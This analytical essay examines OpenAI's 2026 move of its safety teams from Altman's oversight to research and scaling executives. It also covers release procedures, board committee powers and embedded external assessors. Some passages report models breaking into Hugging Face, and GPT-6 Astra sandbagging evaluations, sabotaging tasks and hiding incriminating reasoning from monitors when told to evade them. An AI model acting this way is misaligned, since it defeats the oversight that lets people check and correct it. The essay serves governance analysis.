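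Altman's direct oversight is a rough test of the objection about attention. If his oversight protected safety work, there should be some sign of it between May 2025, when he said Safety Systems reported to him, and March 2026. There is at least one good sign and several bad ones.

### A thin response in March and April

Few people publicly objected to the handover when the news broke, and the most direct criticism came from a satirist. On 26 March SiliconSnark argued that Altman's choice of what to delegate showed his priorities. It said he had kept product, partnerships and engineering and handed off the function that AI companies tell governments they care about most. It ranked OpenAI's concerns by how much of his attention they get, with fundraising first and safety last of five. SiliconSnark conceded that nobody could both manage a trillion-dollar building programme and read every red-teaming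 report.

This gets the order of events wrong. Altman had announced in May 2025 that Simo would run product and much of the business, and Fortune (2026) noted in April that even Friar, the finance chief, had reported to Simo since August 2025. So safety was one of the last things Altman delegated. The complaint would be stronger if it focused on whom he still managed. If the August 2025 forecast of his direct reports was right and still held, he kept managing Peter Welinder, a hardware executive, after he stopped managing the head of safety.

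The Intelligibberish blog post *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* calls the timing "noteworthy" because OpenAI had just finished pretraining Spud and renamed its product organisation. That is a fair point, although any reorganisation at a company that trains models all year will coincide with work on a model.

The Innermost Loop's newsletter post *Welcome to March 25, 2026* (2026) lists the handover, along with the end of Sora, among the steps OpenAI was taking "to clear the runway". The post shares the critics' view that the purpose was speed but raises no objection.

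OpenAI's best-known critics do not appear to have commented publicly on the handover in March or April. These include Brundage and Kokotajlo; Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher; Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy; and The Midas Project, a watchdog group that follows AI companies' promises. Any of them may have posted a line or two on social media. *OpenAI #16*, an April issue of the AI newsletter that Zvi Mowshowitz writes under the pen name thezvi, discusses OpenAI's conduct for thousands of words, much of it on safety, but does not discuss the new reporting lines. He may have discussed them in another issue.

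Most of the criticism that appeared in April was about matters other than the handover. OpenAI had just published a set of policy proposals, and Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, attacked them, writing that the company would need a better response than "we'll try our best to contain it". Nathan Calvin dismissed them as cynical public relations. Adrien Ecoffet, an OpenAI employee who had worked on the proposals, replied that scepticism was reasonable and that "at this stage these are just words".

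Some of the sharpest remarks about OpenAI's safety leadership came in July, when Heidecke resigned. Gizmodo compared the job to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. But it also wrote that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster.

The handover drew little response in the spring, but that doesn't mean people approved of it. The memo's other news drew attention away from it, and people who had argued for years that Altman could not be trusted with safety had little reason to regret that he would no longer oversee it.

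### May 2025 to March 2026

The best evidence that Altman's oversight did some good is a delay he announced on X in July 2025. OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model because it needed time for more safety tests. Anyone can download such a model's weights, and nobody can recall them after release, so this was the right kind of launch to delay. The company released the model in early August. It is unclear whether the delay was Altman's own decision, or whether the safety teams asked him for more time or the board's committee insisted on it.

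The vacancy at the head of preparedness, however, counts against Altman's oversight. Before Scandinaro's appointment, OpenAI had no single head for its work on catastrophic risks for about ten months, and Safety Systems reported to Altman for almost all of that time. The vacancy was partly deliberate, as the company had spread the work across several teams. But by December it had advertised for a new head, evidently because it thought that the arrangement had been a mistake or that the risks had outgrown it. A more attentive chief executive might have reached that conclusion sooner, though Altman did fill the post before he gave up the teams.

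In early December 2025 Altman declared a "code red". According to press reports of his memo, he told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, which was under pressure from Google's Gemini, and to put off other projects such as advertising. One message from the chief executive was enough to shift the priorities of thousands of people toward the product. This does not prove that safety testing suffered, but there is no known memo from those ten months in which he told staff to put safety first in the same way.

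The lawsuits over mental health are harder to use as a test. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Other plaintiffs filed seven more suits in November over deaths and psychological harm. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death. The suits mainly concern GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024, when Murati was still chief technology officer. The courts will therefore be judging design choices made mostly before Altman's May 2025 message.

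The company's response to the suits does fall within the period. In October 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and would relax restrictions on ChatGPT in most cases. He was clearly involved in this safety question, and he chose to loosen the rules. He may have been right that better safeguards allowed it. But anyone who values a chief executive's time on safety has to accept that he may use it to overrule more cautious people.

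Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's safety research on mental health, left about a year after Brundage, according to Gizmodo. That would be the autumn of 2025, when the lawsuits had made mental health one of the company's most urgent problems. Her departure is only weak evidence that anything was wrong, but it does show that having the head of safety report to the chief executive was not enough to keep senior safety staff.

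### The end of Mission Alignment

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team around 11 February 2026, eight days after Scandinaro's appointment and just under six weeks before the handover. According to Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*, the team had six or seven people and was sixteen months old. Achiam, its leader, became OpenAI's "chief futurist", and the others moved to different parts of the company. Reed's *OpenAI shuts down safety team as AI race intensifies* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment on how the change might affect its safety procedures.

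Accounts of the team's work vary. Reed describes technical work to stop models from producing harmful content. Gizmodo calls the team an apparent successor to Superalignment. Intelligibberish describes a broader job, making sure that AGI would "benefit all of humanity". The last description best fits the team's origins, because Achiam took over some projects from Brundage's AGI Readiness team in autumn 2024, while Superalignment's researchers had moved into OpenAI's wider research organisation that May. A group of six or seven people was also too small to do much of the company's technical safety work. Its closure probably removed a place where people could ask whether the company was keeping to its purpose, but did little to reduce testing.

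The closure matters for the argument about attention because Achiam once reported directly to Altman, who named him as one of six direct reports in September 2024. If he still was one in February 2026, then reporting to the chief executive did not prevent the closure of even a very small and cheap team. However, he was not among the five direct reports that Altman was expected to keep, according to The Verge's newsletter in August 2025. He may have lost his direct access first and the team afterwards, the order that people who value access would predict. The public record doesn't show which happened.

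### Was Altman's attention worth having?

Sceptics can reply that the safety teams lost very little in March 2026, because Altman's attention had never been much of a safeguard. They often cite his remark about "vibes" from *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, a profile by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker's issue of 13 April 2026.

Altman's remark circulates in two versions. thezvi quotes it, with the sentences around it, as "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff." The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* has "don't really fit with" instead of "don't match." thezvi's version is probably the original, since it comes from a longer extract. The Decoder also publishes in German, so its wording may have been translated into German and back.

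The Decoder presents the remark as Altman's explanation for why so many safety researchers had left. It was not a comment on the handover, and he may have made it before 24 March. In the passage that thezvi quotes, Altman also insisted that safety was still a priority. When the reporters pressed him for specifics, he offered "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". That is a vague answer from someone who had been directly overseeing those projects since at least the previous May.

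When Farrow and Marantz asked to interview OpenAI researchers working on "existential safety", the prevention of disasters that could end humanity, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." A current OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" objected, writing that he was on the alignment team and that it was "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". He added that particular teams usually dissolve more because of people than because of the work. When asked whether anyone there worked on existential safety under another name, he gave examples such as looking for deceptive behaviour in models. He thought this was as close to existential safety as the Superalignment team's work had been.

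Mowshowitz accepted that the work was real and useful, but complained that most of it improves current and near-future models, and that OpenAI spends less on alignment than would be wise even for purely commercial reasons. Still, if roon was right about the team's size and computing power, the argument about attention looks weaker, because safety research could then do well under a chief executive with little sympathy for its traditions. Roon had an interest in defending his own team, though, and gave no figures.

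The New Yorker profile, in passages that thezvi quotes, also describes a safety breach that Altman knew about. Microsoft had let people in India use an early ChatGPT before finishing a mandatory safety review. Altman briefed OpenAI's board for many hours without mentioning this, and director Tasha McCauley learned of it only when an employee took her aside as she left the meeting. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

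In February 2024, when employees learned of Altman's plan to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture, he told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Leike sent him a message urging him not to suggest falsely that the teams had approved the plan. In both episodes Altman had the information or had access to the safety teams' leaders, but safety did not benefit. Both happened well before May 2025, however, and much of the profile's evidence comes from people who had fallen out with him.

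Some critics had already wanted Altman to have less influence over safety. When he joined the board's new safety committee in May 2024, Fortune (2024) wrote that his oversight of it "could be scrutinized". That month, The Information raised the concern that moving Superalignment's researchers had put more power directly under him. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, read the profile and asked in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone on releasing a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. He wanted outside review of such decisions. The March handover took some of the work away from Altman but gave it to two of his deputies, which none of these critics had asked for.

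### Who settles a dispute

A good answer to the sceptics is that even a chief executive who cares little about safety may be the only manager able to settle a dispute between the safety teams and another part of the company. When two teams disagree, the lowest-ranking manager they share normally decides. The handover changed who that manager was for only some disputes.

| Dispute | Before the memo | After the memo |
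|---|---|---|
| Safety asks research to pause a training run | Altman | Chen |
| Safety asks product to delay a launch | Altman | Altman |
| Security asks Scaling to take machines offline | Altman | Brockman |
| Security asks product to withdraw a feature | Altman | Altman until 3 April, then Brockman |
| Safety and security disagree with each other | Altman | Altman |

The biggest loss was in disputes with research and with Scaling, where the manager of one side now decided the outcome. Altman still decided disputes between safety and product, but Heidecke could no longer bring one to him without either persuading Chen first or going over Chen's head, which few people do to a boss more than once or twice. Chen's support as head of research might well strengthen the case, but if Chen disagreed, Altman might never hear about it.

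OpenAI has been through something similar. Four people who worked on or closely with the Superalignment team told The New Yorker that it received between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's computing power, rather than the 20 per cent it had been promised. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI kept the better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing, saying the commitment had never been realistic. A manager below Altman therefore handled the complaint, although the company had made the promise publicly under his leadership.

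Altman may have known and agreed with her, but hearing the refusal from him would still have helped Leike. When a deputy refuses a request, a team leader can spend months arguing about whether the decision is final. A refusal from the chief executive settles that, so the team leader knows it is time to go to the board, go public or resign.

Friar's position in the spring of 2026 is a more recent comparison. According to Fortune, The Information reported that Altman had left her out of key financial meetings, and that her absence from one was "notable and awkward" because she had joined an earlier discussion of the same subject. If a finance chief who reports to someone other than Altman can be left out of important meetings about money during a record funding round, a head of safety in the same position could be left out of important meetings about a launch. The comparison is imperfect, because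 Altman may have excluded Friar over a disagreement unrelated to her reporting line.

All this still depends on how Altman would have ruled. Suppose the safety teams have ten serious disputes with research in a year, and Altman would side with them in two. If Chen would side with them in three, they are better off with Chen, even though he is judging his own organisation; if he would side with them in only one, they are worse off. So the argument for a direct line to Altman holds only if Altman is more willing than Chen to rule against research. That is plausible, since a chief executive has to face the courts, regulators and the board after a disaster, and a head of research feels that pressure less. But Chen would understand the evidence better, and a strange result in a training log might alarm him more. No public account describes enough of either man's rulings to say which effect is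 larger.

Altman was also not the only person who could decide in favor of safety. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Zico Kolter, the chair of the board's committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had used its power to delay releases. The committee could therefore back the safety teams when a launch was at stake, but it is much less suited to the ordinary disputes over staff, chips and testing time that decide how much the teams know by launch day.

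### Answering to research and Scaling

The objection about conflicts of interest rests on the jobs of the two executives who took over, not on Altman's character or schedule. Chen's success depended on OpenAI training better models than its rivals, and a safety finding can delay his next model. Brockman needed to add computing power and use it efficiently, and security controls can slow down his systems. OpenAI hasn't published the targets it set for either man, so outsiders can't tell how much safety and security counted in judging their work.

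This could matter even if both executives had good intentions. Chen might honestly believe that a worrying test result was a false alarm, partly because he had a deadline to meet. His staff would also know about the deadline, and a tester who expected a cool reception might call a result "unclear" when he would have told somebody else it was "concerning." Chen would then make a reasonable decision based on a softened report.

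Critics made nearly the same argument that April about a much less important matter, OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, an online talk show about technology. OpenAI promised in the contract that the show would keep control of its programming and guests, but the show would report to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political work. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, asked how the show could keep full editorial control while reporting to the company's chief lobbyist, and thezvi thought it had already lost its independence.

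Hardly anyone seems to have applied this reasoning to the safety teams at the time. SiliconSnark was unlikely to, because it had mistaken Chen for a chief risk officer. Its post complained that OpenAI had turned safety into a question of liability, but the more obvious worry was that the teams had been moved under the executive whose models they tested. By July, The Next Web had raised that worry in its report on the change that followed Heidecke's resignation.

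Altman also had a conflict of interest, because he was responsible for OpenAI's revenue and fundraising, so the teams did not have a neutral overseer before the March handover. Critics who object to Chen's and Brockman's conflicts of interest therefore have to argue that their interests were closer to the decisions in question, and so more likely to affect them, than Altman's had been.

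## Who has the power to stop a model's release

Supporters and critics of the handover both assume that it matters whom the head of safety reports to. A third view is that it matters more who has the formal power to stop a launch, what evidence that person must see first, and whether outsiders can check the result. Nobody prominent seems to have made this argument about the handover, but it fits the work of Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that tracks OpenAI's promises to state regulators and writes mostly about the powers of the company's board.

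On this view, the handover was minor because neither OpenAI's published rules for releasing a model nor the board's powers changed that week.

### The written procedure

The rules are in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. OpenAI uses it to track three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too.

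OpenAI's staff first run automated tests on the model. They use a version that hardly ever refuses a request, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each test they set a score in advance that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. The framework does not name the team responsible, but in March 2026 it was mainly the Preparedness team, judging by OpenAI's job advertisements. (The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July, which the company disputes, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.)

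The staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a closer study, such as red teaming by human experts or trials in a biology laboratory.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes stricter conditions.

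The Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members for one-year terms, and can reject its advice or decide without it. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". However, OpenAI has to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. An executive would therefore struggle to hide from staff that they had overruled the group.

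The framework gives the final decision on whether to release the model to "OpenAI Leadership", which it defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them", so Altman can delegate it. Whoever makes the decision also accepts any remaining risk and provides the resources for safeguards.

It is unclear whether Altman handed over the release decision in March 2026. The published passages of his memo do not mention it, and the framework does not require him to announce it. If Altman kept the decision, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations would still go to him, even though Heidecke no longer reported to him. If he gave it to Chen, one executive would develop the model, manage the people who test it, and decide whether to release it. Chen would apparently also appoint the Safety Advisory Group, since the framework gives that task to the same "Leadership" that decides on releases.

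Whoever decides on a release may also lower OpenAI's safety requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its requirements. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's.

### An overdue revision and a second framework

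OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework in 2026. It had promised to review the document at least once a year and "potentially" update it, so the lack of a new version isn't necessarily a breach. But it had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and Astra reached that level before it did so. On 18 August OpenAI promised changes that would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment.

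In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, so the procedure stayed the same.

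Not For Private Gain calls the new framework watered down. The group points out that the framework largely covers models released to the public, leaves out the commitment to halt development at the Critical level, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. It worries that OpenAI will treat the weaker framework as the binding one, because California can fine the company for breaking it.

This criticism is fair about those commitments, but the new framework is broader in other respects. It covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

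### The decision to release Astra

The release of Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, shows how the procedure works in practice. After the first warning on 7 August that Astra might reach that level, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving the model, without waiting for proof. It had already paused some training after other models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

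In further testing by OpenAI, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers during training, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

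Human experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and, in the same announcement, judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

The safeguards had to work against both malicious users and the model itself. In tests using prompts designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also added a system that monitors the model's reasoning and can block unauthorised actions.

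OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges a weakness in the monitoring. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI said that most of these results came from tests in which it had told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

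Reasonable people could disagree about whether that was good enough. The framework leaves this kind of judgement to the chief executive or his designate, but the announcement of 1 September and the safety overview both use "we" throughout and don't identify who made it. Together they describe OpenAI's testing of Astra in detail, but they don't mention what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether Altman approved the release, or whether the board's committee reviewed it.

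There is also some doubt about whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Under the framework, when a model reaches the Critical level in hacking, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August it had not published such a standard. It delayed its largest training run until 28 August but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards "at the moment of need".

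OpenAI could reply that it specified the safeguards in the requirements it drew up that month, and that the framework does not require it to publish them first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some of them, including encryption of the model's saved versions, mandatory alignment tests before internal use and a period of restricted access for staff. This reading of the framework is reasonable, but it means that OpenAI wrote the standard and decided that it had met it within 25 days of the first warning.

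The Critical rating forced OpenAI to spend money and time that it would probably have preferred to spend on training. This supports the view that written rules matter whoever manages the safety teams. However, the rules left the most important judgements to OpenAI's executives, and the public can't tell which executives made them.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The board's Safety and Security Committee is the main formal check on those executives. Its powers grew in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, which OpenAI accepted in a memorandum of understanding with California and a Delaware Statement of No Objection.

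Under these agreements, the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. It oversees how the company develops and releases models, and it can require extra safeguards or halt a release. When the company's directors make safety and security decisions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of shareholders.

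The older Preparedness Framework lets the committee review decisions and demand reports, but mentions only the full board as able to reverse a decision. The attorneys general gave the committee a power of its own that OpenAI's published framework still does not include.

In his court testimony, Kolter described two delays that the committee had formally requested. He added that its requests for information or more data had also held up a model on many other occasions. He said the company did not push back. Not For Private Gain notes that the public knows little about when or why the committee stepped in.

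Two formal delays are good evidence that the committee does more than approve what management sends it. It is less clear why OpenAI's executives did not resist them. They may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays they could easily accept. There is no public record of the committee stopping a release that Altman badly wanted, which would be a better test of its power.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, so his colleagues on the committee were also directors of the company they were overseeing. The agreements required OpenAI to appoint a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. OpenAI had not done so when the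 group published its report in September.

The extent of the committee's authority is also unclear, because OpenAI has not published the contract terms that define "safety and security". The committee's authority plainly covers the release of a dangerous model, but it might not cover a cut to the safety teams' computing budget, which could do as much damage over a year.

### Californian and European rules

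California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must cover the internal governance used to carry it out, but the law does not specify who should be in charge or whom that person should report to. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to a summary by TensorFeed.

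The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further into company structure. Companies that sign the voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR (2025), a research nonprofit that tests AI models, published a sample framework based on the code. The framework's headings on risk responsibility cover defining who does what, providing enough resources and promoting a healthy risk culture.

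The code also describes one way for a company to comply. An executive who runs research or product development may be responsible for the risks from the company's models, but another executive, such as a chief risk officer, should monitor how well those risks are managed. OpenAI would not fit this description well if Chen ran research and was also the only executive monitoring its risks. But the company may have given the monitoring role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, and the code allows other arrangements.

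OpenAI's own document does not make clear who can stop a model's release. In the section on responsibility, OpenAI names two companies but no executives. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for it in the European Union, where its directors oversee the risks.

OpenAI probably did not have to disclose the March handover. Under SB 53, a developer must publish material changes to its framework, and the reasons for them, within 30 days. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks specifies whom the head of safety reports to, so Altman could change the reporting line without amending either. He could also hand over the power to approve releases without an amendment, because the Preparedness Framework already allows it. European regulators may know more than the public, since OpenAI describes its May document as a summary of the framework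 it keeps for the EU code.

### The embedded assessors

Independent evaluators working inside OpenAI might give outsiders a view of how it makes decisions if the law does not. On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

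| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Problems that show up inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
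| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards | Six weeks from early December 2026; no payment |

Apollo Research had argued for this kind of access in September, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders who see a model only just before release also cannot tell whether the company's monitors cover all the ways its own staff use the model.

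Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can read the assessors' report before publication and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It keeps editorial control over the rest and may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

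Apollo's terms are similar. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits essential to the deal.

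Similar redaction rights already applied to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. AI developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information it could disclose.

Critics mostly object that the assessors' access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, and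 compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

None of the published terms gives an assessor the power to stop a release. The board's committee can stop one, and under Transluce's agreement it will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests were missing deception in an unreleased model, it could not tell the public, but the committee would know and could act. Reporting to the committee may turn out to be more useful than the public report.

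### Who raises the alarm

The main objection to relying on formal powers is that someone has to tell the people who hold them when something is wrong. A committee of part-time directors depends on reports from OpenAI's staff instead of running its own tests, and the staff's managers influence what goes into those reports.

Suppose testers decide that a score of 60 per cent on a hacking test would suggest High capability. After three days they get the model to 57 per cent. They think another week would take it past 60, but the launch is close and their manager's manager wants to know whether they are finished. They report, accurately, that the model did not reach the threshold. Without anyone breaking the procedure, the Safety Advisory Group may then conclude that no further action is necessary, and the committee sees a model that passed.

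The framework offers some protection against this. It instructs staff to treat a one-time result as a minimum for what the model can do, and the Safety Advisory Group can order a closer study. An alert member of the group would ask how long the testers had spent on the tests, but that member has to suspect a problem and the testers have to answer frankly.

Any OpenAI employee can also bypass their manager by reporting a suspected breach of the framework under the company's policy for raising concerns, and SB 53 protects employees who do so. Reporting is most useful when somebody has clearly broken a rule, and less useful when a tester thinks that a model needs another week, since few people will file a formal complaint over a small disagreement with their boss.

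Such a tester could talk to the embedded assessors, but the assessors' terms make that difficult. According to NPR, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern quietly.

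The Hugging Face break-in gives the objection a real example. The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have intervened while the models were still in testing. But it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs one OpenAI team saw in May.

Formal powers may matter more, but reporting lines still affect how much time testers get and whether their concerns reach anyone above their manager.

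## Whether safety teams work better inside research or apart from it

Banks, NASA, Boeing and almost every company with a security department have had to decide whether the people who look for danger should work for the people whose projects create it. Their experience suggests that somebody outside the project should judge the evidence, preferably somebody with direct access to the board. It gives little support for requiring that person to report to the chief executive, the arrangement OpenAI ended in March 2026.

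### Banks in the financial crisis

Chief risk officers report to different people at different banks, so researchers can compare the results.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, recorded how US banks were organised in 2006 and measured their shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Their sample had 372 banks, but they had data on the risk chief's reporting line for only 85, mostly large ones. The risk chief reported to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had some other arrangement or no risk chief.

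The 85 banks lost an average of 26 per cent of their share value. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, Aebi and colleagues found that banks with a reporting line to the board did 24 to 33 percentage points better than the 72 banks, while those with a reporting line to the chief executive did 28 to 37 points worse.

This makes banks an awkward precedent for Altman's direct oversight. Heidecke reported to the chief executive before March, and banks in the sample whose risk chief did the same had the worst results. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive who wants growth may neglect a risk chief's warnings. They recommend putting the two executives on the same level, ideally with both reporting to the board.

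However, the study covered only thirteen banks, so one or two disasters among the six could account for much of the difference. Caution may also have led some banks both to choose board reporting and to make safer loans, and the study couldn't rule this out. Taken literally, the numbers would imply that OpenAI gained by moving Heidecke from Altman to almost anybody else, but six banks are too few to support that conclusion.

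Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, had better data on a slightly different question. They scored the strength of risk controls at 72 bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of US banking assets in 2007, for each year from 1994 to 2009. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and well paid compared with the chief executive, and if its board's risk committee met often and included someone with experience in finance.

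The main measure of risk was the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5 per cent of trading days each year, typically 4.7 per cent. Falls were 5.4 to 13.2 per cent smaller at banks that scored one standard deviation higher, so a typical fall would be 4.1 to 4.4 per cent instead of 4.7. The effect is modest, but it also appears when the same bank's controls change over time, which makes it harder to attribute to differences between good banks and bad ones.

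It could still reflect a bank's general attitude to risk. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their controls afterwards any more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli think this fits the idea that some banks are simply aggressive, and so have both weak controls and large losses.

The score does not include whom the risk chief reported to. If rank and pay matter most, the handover's effect depends on whether Heidecke and Scandinaro lost standing. They dropped at least one level, though a head of research who backed them could make up for that.

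A later study with a stronger design, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), found no effect on bank risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US banks with more than $50 billion in assets to have a board risk committee and a chief risk officer who reported to both the committee and the chief executive. Banks with $10 billion to $50 billion needed only the committee. The study used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied.

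Banks in general became less risky after the law, but neither the committee nor the officer seems to have been the reason. Weak evidence even suggested that appointing a risk officer increased risk. Meanwhile, the average number of times a bank used the word "risk" in its annual report rose from 170 to 322.

The study has two weaknesses. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) also wanted to compare banks just above and just below the $50 billion line, but they acknowledged in a summary for a Columbia law blog that too few banks were that size to run the test for risk officers. They also couldn't tell from the banks' filings whom the new officers really reported to. So the study is good evidence that a company can appoint a risk officer to satisfy a regulator and carry on as before, but weaker evidence about officers with real power.

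Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. Pernell and her co-authors attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people feel free to take more risk because they know someone else is managing it. A separate safety group at an AI company could have the same effect on researchers outside the group.

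### NASA and Boeing

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers never obtained them. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam.

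The safety staff who checked the shuttle programme got most of their funding from it. Their representatives attended the meetings about the foam but went along with the analysis instead of challenging it. Critics of Chen's new role would fear something similar, that testers will attend the meetings and know the facts but won't insist on their concerns.

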